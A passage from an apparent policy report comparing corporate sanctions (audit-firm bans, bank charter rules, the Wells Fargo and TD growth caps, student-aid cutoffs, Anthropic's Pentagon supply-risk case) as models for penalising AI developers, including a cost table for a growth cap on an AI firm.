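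The designation resembles a punitive suspension more than its legal basis suggests. The California court found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. If they succeeded, other developers learned that they can lose business by refusing a dangerous use of their models, which is the opposite of the lesson they should draw from a penalty for causing harm. The D.C. Circuit's reading is less troubling, because any customer may insist on its terms. But a developer deciding whether to restrict its models would face the same risk of losing business under either reading.

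Anthropic's two cases also show how much the timing of court review matters. The California court suspended the measures it was reviewing within a month, while the D.C. Circuit refused in April to pause the exclusion in its case. The D.C. Circuit weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company," as MeriTalk quoted the order, against judges interfering in military procurement during a conflict. A small developer might not have survived the wait for the September ruling.

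On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The exclusion was still in force on November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The full court had reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018.

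## Audit firms barred from practice: Arthur Andersen, ChuoAoyama and PwC in China

An audit firm checks a company's accounts and gives investors an opinion on whether the accounts are reliable. US public companies must have an independent auditor, so they can't wait for a banned firm to return. They also need an auditor their investors trust. A ban therefore threatens an audit firm far more than exclusion from public contracts threatened BP or Boeing, which had many other customers.

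Since 2002, three large audit firms have lost the right to audit, permanently or temporarily. Arthur Andersen collapsed, which left the largest US companies with a choice of four auditors instead of five. ChuoAoyama, PwC's Japanese affiliate, lost a third of its clients around the time of a two-month suspension and closed the next year. PwC's firm in mainland China survived a six-month ban.

### The end of Arthur Andersen

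Before the Enron scandal, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had fined Andersen $7 million over its audits of Waste Management, in a settlement that was unprecedented at the time, and obtained a permanent injunction against further violations. Andersen also paid $110 million to settle lawsuits over Sunbeam and $217 million over the Baptist Foundation of Arizona (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012, *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*).

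In the fall of 2001 the energy company Enron, Andersen's biggest client, collapsed in an accounting scandal. As the SEC began to investigate, Andersen employees destroyed Enron records. Samuel Buell, one of the prosecutors, later described the negotiations in a book excerpted in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability*. The Justice Department offered Andersen a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file charges but don't seek a conviction if the company keeps its promises. Andersen refused because it wanted the department to clear it completely. Prosecutors indicted the firm in March 2002 and offered the agreement again, but Andersen still refused. In June a jury convicted it of obstructing justice.

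Andersen's conviction barred it from auditing public companies without a separate decision by a regulator, because SEC rules suspend convicted felons from practicing before the commission. The firm agreed to stop these audits by the end of August. The court's sentence was a fine of $500,000 and five years' probation, but Ainslie's *Indicting Corporations Revisited* reports that about 28,000 people in the United States lost their jobs at the firm. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, because the jury instructions had not properly required proof that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. By then the firm had no audit practice to return to, and a court can't restore lost clients the way it can order the government to repay a fine.

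How much of the collapse was due to the prosecution is unclear. Andersen had begun to lose clients in 2000, and Buell recalls that more left after Enron failed but before any charges. But Barton (2005), cited by Skinner and Srinivasan, found that 95% of the switches away from Andersen came after the indictment. Timing may explain some of this, since many companies would have waited to finish their 2001 audits before changing firms. Still, many clients left before the verdict, when Andersen could legally continue to audit them, because they could not risk their auditor losing its right to sign their accounts in the middle of the year.

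*Indicting Corporations Revisited* acknowledges that many problems contributed to Andersen's end but draws a clear causal link between the conviction and the firm's inability to audit public companies. Andersen might have survived as a smaller firm if it had accepted the agreement, but it had little chance after the indictment.

Because the law requires audits, nearly all of Andersen's public-company work had to go to other auditors. Only 13% of these clients chose a firm outside the remaining four, according to GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003). In a survey of large companies, half of the 34 respondents that had recently left Andersen had followed their Andersen partner to a new firm. Closing a bad auditor prevents little harm if the same people audit the same companies at another firm. Because partners moved, the figure of 28,000 lost jobs also overstates how many people ended up out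 of work.

### From five large firms to four

Eight large firms dominated US auditing in the 1980s. Mergers reduced them to five, and the Justice Department's prosecution of Andersen left four. Mergers therefore caused most of the concentration, but the loss of Andersen was sudden, and nobody had reviewed its effect on competition beforehand. In the late 1990s, a few years before the prosecution, the department had raised objections to a merger between two of the largest firms, which then abandoned it.

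GAO's *Audits of Public Companies* (2008) found that the four firms audited 98% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue in 2006, the same share as in 2002. About 80% of the large companies GAO surveyed said they would have at most three alternatives if they had to change auditors, and 57% considered the number of firms inadequate. Some had fewer alternatives in practice, because an auditor must be independent and may not also provide the company with certain other services, such as bookkeeping.

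The market for auditing small companies, by contrast, became more competitive. The four firms audited 44% of companies with less than $100 million in revenue in 2002 but only 22% in 2006. They were short of staff after Andersen's collapse and busy with new legal requirements, so they dropped some small clients or charged more than these clients would pay. Smaller audit firms took over many of them.

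Between 2000 and 2006, the median audit fee, as a percentage of the client's assets, nearly tripled for companies with over $1 billion in revenue and more than quadrupled for those with under $100 million. GAO attributed most of the increase to causes other than market concentration. In its statistical model, large companies in industries where the audit market was 10% more concentrated than average paid only about 0.5% more. Companies that had completed the new audit of internal controls required by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 paid about 45% more. However, comparing industries may miss an increase that affected all of them at once, which the loss of a fifth firm could have caused. GAO could not conclude that fees were competitive.

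GAO was more worried about the loss of another firm. It measured concentration with a standard index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares, on which four equal firms would score 2,500 and three about 3,300. The US audit market scored 2,300 in 2006, and the government regarded anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. When GAO simulated the exit of the smallest of the four firms, distributing its clients as Andersen's had been, the score rose to roughly 3,000. Large companies might then have had only one or two alternatives to their current auditor.

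### ChuoAoyama's two months

ChuoAoyama audited Kanebo, a Japanese cosmetics company that overstated its income by about 200 billion yen ($1.9 billion) over five years. Prosecutors charged three of the firm's auditors, who pleaded guilty in March 2006. On May 10, Japan's Financial Services Agency suspended the firm's audit business for two months, although the financial community had expected a modest fine.

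To limit the damage, the agency started the suspension on July 1, after most Japanese companies had finished their annual reports and shareholder meetings. The accountants' professional body discouraged rivals from poaching clients. PwC split its Japanese business in two. Most of ChuoAoyama carried on under the name Misuzu, while a smaller new firm, Aarata, took selected clients, including Sony and Toyota. Aarata was not suspended, so PwC kept some of its most valuable business running throughout. Unlike the trucking companies that reopened under new names, PwC did this openly and said it had chosen staff who met its standards.

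Skinner and Srinivasan used these events to test whether clients leave an auditor because of its reputation. In the United States, clients may also leave a failing auditor because it could not pay if investors sued it. Investors in Japan almost never sued auditors, so that motive was largely absent there. Skinner and Srinivasan identified the auditors of about 2,150 companies listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange in each year from 2001 to 2007.

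ChuoAoyama had 469 of these clients before the suspension. A year later, 107 of them (23%) had left PwC's Japanese firms altogether. Other large auditors typically lost about 1% of their clients in a year. Another 52 ChuoAoyama clients had moved to Aarata. The researchers estimated that being a ChuoAoyama client made a company 23 percentage points more likely to change auditors that year, after allowing for differences in size, growth, profitability and other factors.

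They could date the decisions of 453 clients:

| Choice | Clients | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had no auditor during the suspension, then returned | 99 | 22% |
| Hired a temporary auditor, then returned | 199 | 44% |
| Moved to a new auditor for good | 155 | 34% |

Larger companies, and those whose share prices implied more future growth, were more likely to leave, while companies run by a major shareholder were less likely to. This fits the idea that clients left because they needed investors to trust their accounts. But the clients' shares performed only about 0.15% worse than expected on the days around the main events.

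The suspension, PwC's split and the guilty pleas all came within about two months, so the study can't fully separate their effects. But in the previous year, when prosecutors searched ChuoAoyama's offices and charged its auditors, its number of clients fell only from 471 to 469, so bad news alone was apparently not enough to make many clients leave. The suspension also made leaving easier, according to the study, because clients had to look for a temporary auditor anyway and could then stay with it.

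ChuoAoyama's two-month suspension came in a quiet season, so the firm probably lost much more money from clients who never returned than from the work it missed. Shortening a ban to spare a firm may therefore reduce its losses less than the regulator expects.

Japanese law required companies to have an auditor at all times, but the agency doubted that all of the suspended firm's clients could find a temporary one. It seems to have tolerated the 99 that went without one.

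### Whether the suspension closed the firm

Misuzu announced its closure in February 2007, five and a half months after the suspension ended. Skinner and Srinivasan argue that the suspension did not cause the closure. Partners had stayed with the firm while clients were leaving, and the client departures had stopped between September 1 and mid-December. Then accounting irregularities came to light at Nikko Cordial, another client, and the firm soon decided to close, which it did in July.

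That argument is persuasive about the immediate cause, but a stronger firm might have survived the Nikko Cordial scandal. Misuzu faced this second scandal with a third fewer clients than ChuoAoyama had had, under an unfamiliar name, and with a regulator that had already shown it would act. Some press reports said its managers closed it to avoid losing more clients, while others described the decision as PwC's.

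The closure moved audit teams to other firms more than it replaced them. Of the clients with available data that left for rival firms in 2006, none kept a partner who had previously signed its accounts. By 2007, after the closure, 27% to 54% of the former clients at each of the new firms again had a partner who had signed for ChuoAoyama. The temporary suspension, which let clients choose whether to leave, therefore gave those who left new auditors more reliably than the closure did.

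### PwC after Evergrande

PwC's next big ban was over its audit of Evergrande, a Chinese property developer that defaulted on its debts in 2021. In March 2024 China's securities regulator accused the company of overstating its sales in mainland China by nearly $80 billion over the two years that preceded the default. By August PwC China was telling clients to expect a six-month ban, according to The Irish Times' *PwC China braced for 6-month ban over Evergrande audit* (2024).

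In September, the authorities barred PwC Zhong Tian, the mainland firm, from signing off on any financial results in China for six months. They also closed its Guangzhou branch and imposed penalties of more than 400 million yuan ($56 million), the heaviest yet for an international accounting firm in the country, according to ABC News' *China hands PwC a 6-month ban and fine over audit*.

Many of PwC's clients left before the decision. According to Grapevine's *PwC Faces Six-Month Ban in China Over Evergrande Audit*, the firm had already lost two-thirds of its accounting revenue from mainland-listed companies that year and was speeding up layoffs. As with Andersen, much of the penalty came before the ban. This makes it hard for a regulator to match the penalty to the offense, because clients decide how large the penalty is before the regulator has finished its work.

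The ban ended in March 2025, and the firm stayed in business. But changing auditors takes effort, so a company that has hired a new one has little reason to switch back. Under Chinese rules, state-owned and listed companies should also be extremely cautious about auditors that have received heavy penalties in the past three years, so the firm was likely to remain at a disadvantage well after the ban.

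Hong Kong's audit regulator imposed a narrower sanction for the same scandal. In April 2026 it fined PwC's Hong Kong firm HK$300 million (about $38 million) and barred it for six months from taking on new clients that are "public interest entities," mostly listed companies. AFRC (2026) announced that existing clients could reappoint the firm. The firm must also report regularly on its remedial work for a year. Like the limit on Boeing's production, the ban restricts growth without forcing current customers to go elsewhere.

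| Firm | What it could not do | What clients did | What became of the firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arthur Andersen, 2002 | Audit public companies after its conviction | Most left before the verdict or soon after | Ended its audit practice within six months of the indictment |
| ChuoAoyama, 2006 | Carry out most audit work for two months | A third left for good | Closed in 2007 after another scandal |
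| PwC Zhong Tian, 2024–25 | Sign accounts for six months | Many left before the ban | Stayed in business |
| PwC in Hong Kong, 2026 | Take new listed clients for six months | Existing clients could stay | Stayed in business |

### Convicted companies that survived

Andersen's collapse persuaded many lawyers that a criminal conviction, or even an indictment, destroys a company. Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, checked this against a public database of convictions and found no publicly traded company that had failed because of a conviction from 2001 to 2010.

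An early version of Markoff's paper covered 51 convicted companies, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*. Thirty-six were still trading on the same stock exchange without a merger or a change of name. Eleven had merged with or sold themselves to other companies on favorable terms. Four had failed, but for reasons Markoff considered unrelated to their convictions. Andersen was outside his study because it was a partnership with no traded shares.

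One weakness of his result is that prosecutors choose whom to convict. If they offered agreements to the companies most likely to collapse, the convicted companies would be unusually likely to survive. Prosecutors can also convict a subsidiary that has little to lose, as they did with Pfizer. Even without such selection, 51 convictions with no resulting failure would be fairly likely if the true risk of failure were a few percent.

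Still, Markoff is probably right about most companies, and his explanation also accounts for Andersen. He proposes asking whether a conviction threatens the company's core business. A manufacturer convicted of pollution can usually keep making and selling its products, whereas Andersen's conviction took away its right to do the work its clients paid for.

Customers' reactions differ too. Alexander and Arlen argue in *Does Conviction Matter* that a company's reputation suffers when its offense suggests to those who deal with it that it may harm them in the future. An oil spill doesn't change the gasoline BP sells to drivers, but companies hire an auditor for a signature that can be trusted, and misconduct in one audit casts doubt on the firm's other audits.

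A company facing suspension can therefore take little reassurance from Markoff's finding. A ban on operating stops a company's core business by design, while a conviction threatens that business in only a few cases. ChuoAoyama and PwC Zhong Tian are closer comparisons. Both firms were still operating when their bans ended, but they lost many clients.

### Whether the survivors took more care

Some evidence suggests that audits improved after the four remaining US firms saw a competitor disappear. In the survey for GAO's *Public Accounting Firms*, 43% of large companies said the quality of their audits had risen over the past decade, and 19% said it had fallen. Among those that had changed auditors in the last two years, about half found the new auditor better and fewer than a fifth found it worse. In GAO's 2008 report, most of those who commented on audit quality saw an improvement.

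But some of the executives credited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which, among other changes, restricted the non-audit services auditors could sell to audit clients and created a board that inspects the largest audit firms every year. These inspections could explain the improvement even if auditors did not fear Andersen's fate. Executives are also questionable judges of audit quality, since some may prefer an auditor who asks fewer questions.

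The evidence from Japan is less encouraging. Murase, Numata and Takeda conclude in *Reputation of Low-Quality Big 4 and Non-Big 4 Auditors* that auditors became less sensitive to reputation after Misuzu collapsed. This may be because clients had fewer large firms to choose from, which would make a good reputation less valuable. If so, a ban that destroys one firm can weaken the remaining firms' incentive to be careful.

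PwC's record also suggests that the Japanese closure had little effect on its auditors elsewhere. In 2007 its chief executive, Samuel DiPiazza, said of the closure, "I think we have sent the message." According to AFRC, PwC's auditors later let Evergrande's managers swap the properties chosen for inspection, and disregarded their own site visits, which showed that buildings recorded as complete were still under construction. PwC is a network of separate national firms, and more than a decade had passed, so this is not a direct test of deterrence.

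AFRC's findings suggest why a threat against the firm might not have deterred the people doing the audit. The partner in charge got more than 80% of his revenue from Evergrande's group, and his office judged partners mainly on client relationships and revenue. Losing Evergrande would have hurt him immediately, while a ban on the whole firm was a remote prospect whose effects he would have shared with thousands of colleagues. Coffee's point about managers and profit targets applies here too, even though the firm's partners were supposed to guard against that pressure.

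### KPMG and the fear of another Andersen

The next large US audit firm to face criminal charges was KPMG, which had sold tax shelters that helped wealthy clients evade at least $2.5 billion in taxes. In August 2005, three months after the Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction, KPMG admitted wrongdoing and accepted a deferred prosecution agreement. It paid $456 million, gave up parts of its tax practice and took on an outside monitor. Alberto Gonzales, the attorney general, explained that convicting an organization can hurt innocent workers and even the national economy. Unlike Andersen, KPMG kept auditing, and the number of large firms stayed at four.

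This was probably a sensible way to handle KPMG, because the restriction applied to the business where the misconduct had happened and spared the uninvolved audit clients. But the other large firms could see that the government was reluctant to lose any of them. Unlike in Coffee's deterrence trap, the government had a penalty that was more than large enough, but using it would have hurt the market too much.

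Punishing individuals instead might have restored some deterrence. Prosecutors charged former KPMG partners and employees, but a judge dismissed the charges against 13 of them because the government had pressured KPMG to stop paying their legal fees. GAO also reported proposals to act only against the responsible partners and employees of an audit firm, but some academics and others thought this would reduce firms' incentive to do good work.

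Deferred prosecution spread well beyond auditors, and federal prosecutors came to prefer it for publicly held companies. Corporate defense lawyers had cited Andersen to argue that the government should rarely charge a company. They had a commercial interest in the subject. *Big Law's Sixth Amendment*, by Weisselberg and Li, describes new prosecution policies as having created enormous business opportunities for large law firms.

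Buell draws the opposite lesson from the case he tried. He agrees that the damage to a convicted company's reputation is powerful and uncontrollable. But he thinks prosecutors must prosecute a company that refuses an orderly settlement, because otherwise no company would take the threat seriously. Markoff wants more convictions for the same reason and would reserve agreements for companies whose core business is at risk. Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, calls the current system "more carrots than sticks" and notes that even record fines seldom affect a company's share price.

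Alexander and Arlen defend the agreements, arguing that prosecutors can impose the same fines, reforms and public admissions with or without a conviction, and that leniency encourages companies to report misconduct and help convict the individuals responsible. This is a good argument for most companies, because a conviction adds little to those penalties. It is weaker for an auditor, because the agreement spares it the penalty it fears most, which is being barred from practice, as Andersen was after its conviction.

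A government can make a threat to bar a firm more credible by preparing for the firm's absence. After Andersen's indictment, the SEC gave the firm's clients more time to file audited accounts and set up hotlines for companies and investors. By 2008 it was working with foreign regulators on plans for the loss of another large auditor. Such plans can keep clients supplied with audits for a few months, but they can't create a fifth large audit firm. More than 70% of the smaller audit firms GAO surveyed did not want large public companies as clients, and those that did had trouble finding enough staff. A regulator of AI developers could also find too few firms able to replace a suspended one.

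## Charter revocation and the growth cap on Wells Fargo

Governments are as reluctant to close a large bank as a large audit firm. Since 1992, US regulators have had the power to end a bank's charter after a money-laundering conviction, but they didn't use it in the first 32 years. In 2018 the Federal Reserve took a milder measure against Wells Fargo, letting it keep all its business but capping its growth. The cap lasted more than seven years and may have cost the bank tens of billions of dollars, but customers kept their accounts.

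### Two kinds of charter

An ordinary US company gets its charter from a state. The charter creates the corporation, which can then own property, sign contracts and sue. A bank also needs permission to take deposits. National banks get both their charter and this permission from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury. Other banks get their charters from states.

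States dissolve many companies every year for failing to pay fees or file annual reports, and a company can usually get its charter back by paying what it owes. These cases don't involve serious wrongdoing, so they shouldn't count as evidence that states revoke charters to punish it.

Dissolution for wrongdoing is much rarer. Governments traditionally sought it through a writ called *quo warranto* (Latin for "by what authority"), which required a corporation to justify its use of its powers in court. New York's attorney general now sues under state statutes. *People v. National Rifle Association of America*, a 2022 ruling available on FindLaw, reviews the state's earlier cases. In 1890 New York's highest court approved the dissolution of a sugar refiner for joining a trust that suppressed competition. Later targets included a school that spent refunds it owed to former students, and a leasing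 company that tricked small businesses into unfair contracts for credit card equipment.

The best-known dissolutions of the 1990s came from a 1998 settlement in which the large cigarette makers agreed with most US states to dissolve the Tobacco Institute, the Council for Tobacco Research and the Center for Indoor Air Research (copy from the Idaho Attorney General, 2018). The Tobacco Institute handled the industry's public relations and the Council for Tobacco Research funded research, according to SNAC's *New York (State). Dept. of Law*. The settlement also regulated any new tobacco trade associations, which made it harder for the industry to bring the old ones back under new names. But the cigarette makers kept their charters and continued to sell cigarettes.

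### The attempt to dissolve the NRA

In August 2020 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group with more than five million members. She accused its leader, Wayne LaPierre, and other executives of spending millions of dollars of the group's money on themselves. The NRA filed for bankruptcy in Texas and announced that it was "dumping New York," but a judge dismissed the bankruptcy case because the NRA had filed it to escape her lawsuit.

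In March 2022 Justice Joel Cohen rejected the attempt to dissolve the NRA, calling dissolution "the last option, not the first." Under New York precedent, the attorney general had to show a grave, substantial and continuing abuse that harmed the public. Cohen found that the alleged misconduct had mainly hurt the NRA, its members and its donors. James had not claimed that the group existed mainly to break the law, or that it could not do its legitimate work under new leaders. Dissolution could also affect its members' freedom of speech and assembly.

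Because James's other claims already covered the financial misconduct, Cohen also considered dissolution "disproportionate and not narrowly tailored," as quoted in New York Business Divorce's *New York Judge Spares NRA Corporate Death Penalty* (2022). Those claims went ahead, including her demands that LaPierre repay money and lose his job. He resigned in January 2024, and a jury found him liable the next month. James was therefore able to hold the person responsible to account through milder measures, without closing the organization.

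An AI developer whose model had killed hospital patients could not use the NRA's main defense, that its conduct had not harmed the public. But a single disaster after one skipped test might not count as a continuing abuse, and a court would probably ask why replacing managers or suspending the model was not enough.

### A bank penalty that nobody used

Congress passed the 1992 law after the collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which had allegedly served drug traffickers and dictators. According to BankersOnline's *New Bank Secrecy Legislation Passed!*, an earlier proposal to make revocation mandatory after a money-laundering conviction was defeated.

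The final law makes only the hearing mandatory. If a court convicts a national bank of money laundering, the OCC must announce that it intends to end the bank's charter and schedule a hearing. After a conviction for certain related offenses, such as failing to maintain controls against money laundering, it may do so. The U.S. Code's *Violation of provisions of chapter* lists five factors for the OCC to weigh:

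- whether directors or senior executives knew of the crime or took part
- whether the bank had policies meant to prevent it
- whether the bank cooperated fully with investigators
- whether it has added controls since
- whether the local community would lose adequate banking services

The law gives the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) a similar power to end the deposit insurance of state-chartered banks.

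In the fall of 2024, American Banker's *The anti-money-laundering lever that regulators have never used* reported that no bank had lost its charter under the law. HSBC, which let drug cartels launder more than $881 million, received a deferred prosecution agreement in 2012, and the parent of U.S. Bank received one in 2018. Riggs Bank pleaded guilty to a related offense in 2005, but another bank had already agreed to buy it.

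TD Bank, the US arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion, was a harder case. From January 2018 to April 2024 it did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. In October 2024 the bank and its holding company pleaded guilty, and they paid about $3.1 billion to prosecutors and regulators. But their pleas did not trigger a hearing:

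| Conviction | Consequence under the 1992 law |
| --- | --- |
| The bank, for money laundering | The OCC must hold a hearing |
| The bank, for failing to maintain controls or file accurate reports | The OCC may hold a hearing |
| The bank, for conspiracy to do these things (its actual plea) | None, because the law does not list conspiracy |
| The holding company, for failures of controls and reports (its actual plea) | None, because the law covers only banks |

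Warren (2024), a Democratic senator, called this "absurd legal gymnastics" in a letter to the Justice Department. The department replied that it had consulted the OCC and other regulators and had weighed 11 factors, including harm to employees, shareholders and the public. It did not directly answer her charge that it had chosen the pleas to avoid a hearing, but her charge seems likely to be true. Prosecutors had spared Pfizer in a similar way.

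Daniel Stipano, a former OCC official, said in American Banker's *Chopra calls on FDIC to step up AML enforcement after TD case* that a hearing on a bank's deposit insurance would probably cause the bank to fail, whatever the outcome, because customers would rush to withdraw their money. A law that requires a hearing after conviction can therefore be almost as severe as one that requires revocation.

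Rohit Chopra, a member of the FDIC's board, wanted to close the gaps with a draft policy that called for a hearing after any bank's conviction related to money laundering, including conspiracy. In *Statement of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra, Member, FDIC Board of Directors*, he pointed out that a hearing could end in a milder penalty than losing insurance, such as a ban on new insured accounts. Stipano warned that the change could make criminal cases harder to settle. Widening the triggers for a hearing would make the threat harder to evade on paper, but it would do little to ease the fear of a bank run that makes officials reluctant to carry it out.

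### The cap on Wells Fargo

Under pressure to meet sales targets, Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The scandal became public in 2016, and other abuses followed. On February 2, 2018, the Federal Reserve (the Fed) barred the company from increasing its total assets beyond their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. A bank's assets are mostly its loans, securities and cash.

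Under the growth cap, Wells Fargo could still take deposits and make loans, as the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) explained. The Fed said it imposed the cap because the company had put growth ahead of managing its risks. Every director had to sign the order, and the company agreed to replace four of them that year.

The cap was a corrective order because it would end when Wells Fargo improved its governance and risk management. It also resembled the sanctions between a fine and the loss of a license in Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid.

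Wells Fargo expected to lose $300 million to $400 million in profit in 2018, according to the Oman Observer's *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over scandal* (2018). That was less than 2% of the previous year's profit of about $22 billion. The bank planned to cut some corporate deposits and trading assets to make room for its main businesses.

The cost of the cap rose as competitors grew. JPMorgan Chase's assets grew from about $2.5 trillion at the end of 2017 to about $4 trillion at the end of 2024. If Wells Fargo had grown at the same rate and earned 1% a year on the extra assets, it would have made about $11 billion more in 2024 and roughly $40 billion more over the seven years. This estimate is probably too high, because the scandal would have slowed Wells Fargo's growth anyway and JPMorgan bought a failed bank in 2023. Even a quarter of the estimate would be many times the first-year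 cost that Wells Fargo forecast.

The cap also affected some customers. *Fed puts brakes on Wells Fargo* (Kerber, 2018) reported that the cap would make it harder for the bank to increase lending. In April 2020 the Fed relaxed the cap to let Wells Fargo make more emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic, and required the bank to give up the profits from them. The Fed could fix this problem with a narrow exception, without ending the penalty.

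### Why it took seven years

Wells Fargo (2018) said it was confident of meeting the Fed's requirements and would submit plans within 60 days. The company then had to carry out those plans and pay for an independent review before the Fed made its own assessment. It had to strengthen its board's oversight and rebuild its controls across the whole company. Wells Fargo changed chief executives in 2019, so much of the work fell to new managers.

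The Fed lifted the cap on June 3, 2025. Fed governor Michael Barr credited focused management, strong board oversight and strict supervision, according to RegReport's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). The rest of the order stayed in force until Wells Fargo showed that its improvements were effective and completed a second outside review. When the Federal Reserve (2026) ended the order in March 2026, it said the work had "spanned nearly a decade."

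Critics disagreed about whether the cap was too harsh or too lenient. *Implications of the Federal Reserve's Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo*, from the law firm Paul, Weiss, called the order unprecedented. A limit on total assets is also a blunt response to fake accounts, which add almost nothing to a bank's assets. Warren wanted a stronger penalty and urged the Fed in 2021 to break up the company. After the Fed lifted the cap, the House Financial Services Committee Democrats sent the Fed a letter listing further penalties against Wells Fargo, including a $35 million fine for failing to act in the best interest of investment clients. Later penalties can concern earlier conduct, so the list doesn't prove that the cap failed.

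The cap put lasting pressure on Wells Fargo to change, but there is little sign that it deterred TD. TD left most of its transactions unmonitored from a month before the Fed's order until six years after it. TD's managers may have seen little connection between fake accounts and money laundering, but the Fed had punished Wells Fargo for putting growth ahead of controls, and the OCC later accused TD of the same thing.

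### TD's cap

The OCC imposed its own growth cap in October 2024, limiting TD's US banks to $434 billion in assets. If the banks miss their deadlines for repairing their controls, the OCC can also order them to shrink by up to 7%. That power addresses a weakness of the cap on Wells Fargo, which put little extra pressure on a bank content to stay the same size.

According to American Banker's *TD Bank has shrunk U.S. assets by $48B since asset cap*, TD made room under the cap by selling $25 billion of securities and reducing less promising lending, which brought its US assets down to $386 billion by July 2025. Place (2026), in *For TD Bank, US is source of both profits and headaches*, reported that its US profits were growing rapidly. A bank that can drop its least profitable business and expand the rest may lose much less than the size of the cap suggests.

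TD's cap was still in force in May 2026, according to American Banker's *Strong U.S. results drive bottom line growth for TD*. In December, TD said it had spent $561 million on the repairs that year and expected to finish management's part in 2027. It also plans to open 100 US branches by the end of 2028 if regulators approve (BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026)).

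### A growth cap for an AI developer

A growth cap would let an AI developer keep serving its customers while limiting how it could expand. Unlike a ban on operating, it would cost the developer little at first and more as time passed. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a developer earns $20 million a day, and that this would otherwise double over the next year at a steady pace. If a cap holds profit at $20 million, the loss over T days is

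cost of the cap = ½ × ($20 million ÷ 365) × T².

| Length of the cap | Lost profit |
| --- | --- |
| 90 days | $0.2 billion |
| 180 days | $0.9 billion |
| 256 days | $1.8 billion |
| 365 days | $3.7 billion |

A complete 90-day ban would cost the developer $1.8 billion, not counting customers who never return. The cap would take more than eight months to cost as much, and it would cost nothing if the developer weren't growing. But doubling the cap's length quadruples its cost, so the longer it lasts, the more reason the developer has to finish its repairs.

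The regulator would have to decide what to freeze. A bank already reports its total assets every quarter, but AI developers have no equally obvious measure of size.

| What the cap freezes | What continues | How the developer could adapt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New models | Sales of existing models, even to new customers | Build better products around the old models |
| Computing capacity for serving customers | Existing services, and new models that fit within the limit | Favor the customers who pay most, or make models cheaper to run |
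| Number of customers | Service to existing customers | Sell more to each customer |

If the regulator froze capacity, the developer would probably cut free users and low-paying customers first, as TD cut its less promising loans. A clinic that paid little could then lose its service even though the cap allowed existing services to continue. The regulator would also have to count rented capacity and sales through other companies, or the developer could grow through its partners.

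A freeze on new models seems easier to enforce, because a public release is hard to hide. It also penalizes the developer in the activity where it was careless. The freeze would need an exception for security fixes and safer replacements, and the developer might try to pass off a more capable model as one of these.

In the hospital case, the regulator would still need a separate order to take the model the criminals used offline, and could add the cap to make the developer repair its testing. It would need to check the repairs much faster than the Fed did. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a freeze as long as Wells Fargo's would probably put the developer out of the frontier market.

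## Colleges cut off from federal student aid

The harm that a suspension prevents depends partly on where the company's customers go. Good data on this are rare, but they exist for US colleges. By September 1995, the Department of Education had sanctioned more than 1,200 for-profit colleges because too many of their former students had defaulted on federal loans. Economists later estimated that community colleges, which are public and much cheaper, absorbed about two-thirds of the lost enrollment. Rival for-profit colleges also lost some students.

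### The default-rate rule

Students can use federal loans and grants only at colleges that the department has approved. A college that loses its approval may keep teaching, but its students have to find the money elsewhere. This is a severe penalty for a for-profit college. More than half of them get at least 70% of their revenue from federal aid, according to Darolia, in *What Happens to Students When the Federal Government Sanctions Colleges?*

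In 1989 the department began publishing each college's cohort default rate, the percentage of its borrowers who default within two years of having to start repaying. For most of the 1990s, a college lost access to federal loans if its rate was too high (generally 25% or more) three years in a row. It lost access for the rest of the year in which the sanction began and the next two years. If the rate exceeded 40% in a single year, the college could also lose Pell Grants, the main federal grants for low-income students.

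Most colleges appealed, which took one to two years. They kept their aid in the meantime but had to repay the loans if they lost. Still, 95% of the sanctions threatened from 1997 to 2000 took effect. In the deterrence formula, q was therefore close to 1 for a college that crossed the threshold, so the penalty was far more certain than most that airlines, banks or military contractors have faced.

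### Where the students went

Cellini, Darolia and Turner (2020), in *Where Do Students Go When For-Profit Colleges Lose Federal Aid?*, counted the Pell Grant recipients at each college every year. The usual federal statistics would have missed most for-profit colleges. They listed 323 in 1988, while the Pell records included 2,791, according to the study's online appendix.

The researchers treated each county as a separate market because few students took distance courses at the time. If a for-profit college in a county received a sanction in 1992, for example, they compared the change in that county's enrollment with the change in similar counties over the same years. They could make this comparison many times because sanctions came in different years and affected some counties more than others.

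| Colleges in the county | Change in Pell Grant recipients after a sanction |
| --- | --- |
| The sanctioned for-profit college | −68% |
| Each of the other for-profit colleges | About −2% |
| Each community college | About +7% |
| All colleges together | About −2% |

The decline at the other for-profit colleges is surprising, since they offered the closest substitutes. The researchers think that news of a sanction damaged the reputation of the whole industry. In 1991 the founder of one for-profit college told a newspaper, "Any damage to any private career school affects every other school." In Cellini and colleagues' April 2018 draft, the damage was generally greatest among colleges that taught the same subject as the sanctioned ones, such as hairdressing or engineering trades. Students may have been right to become wary, but well-run colleges then lost students because of their rivals'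 failures.

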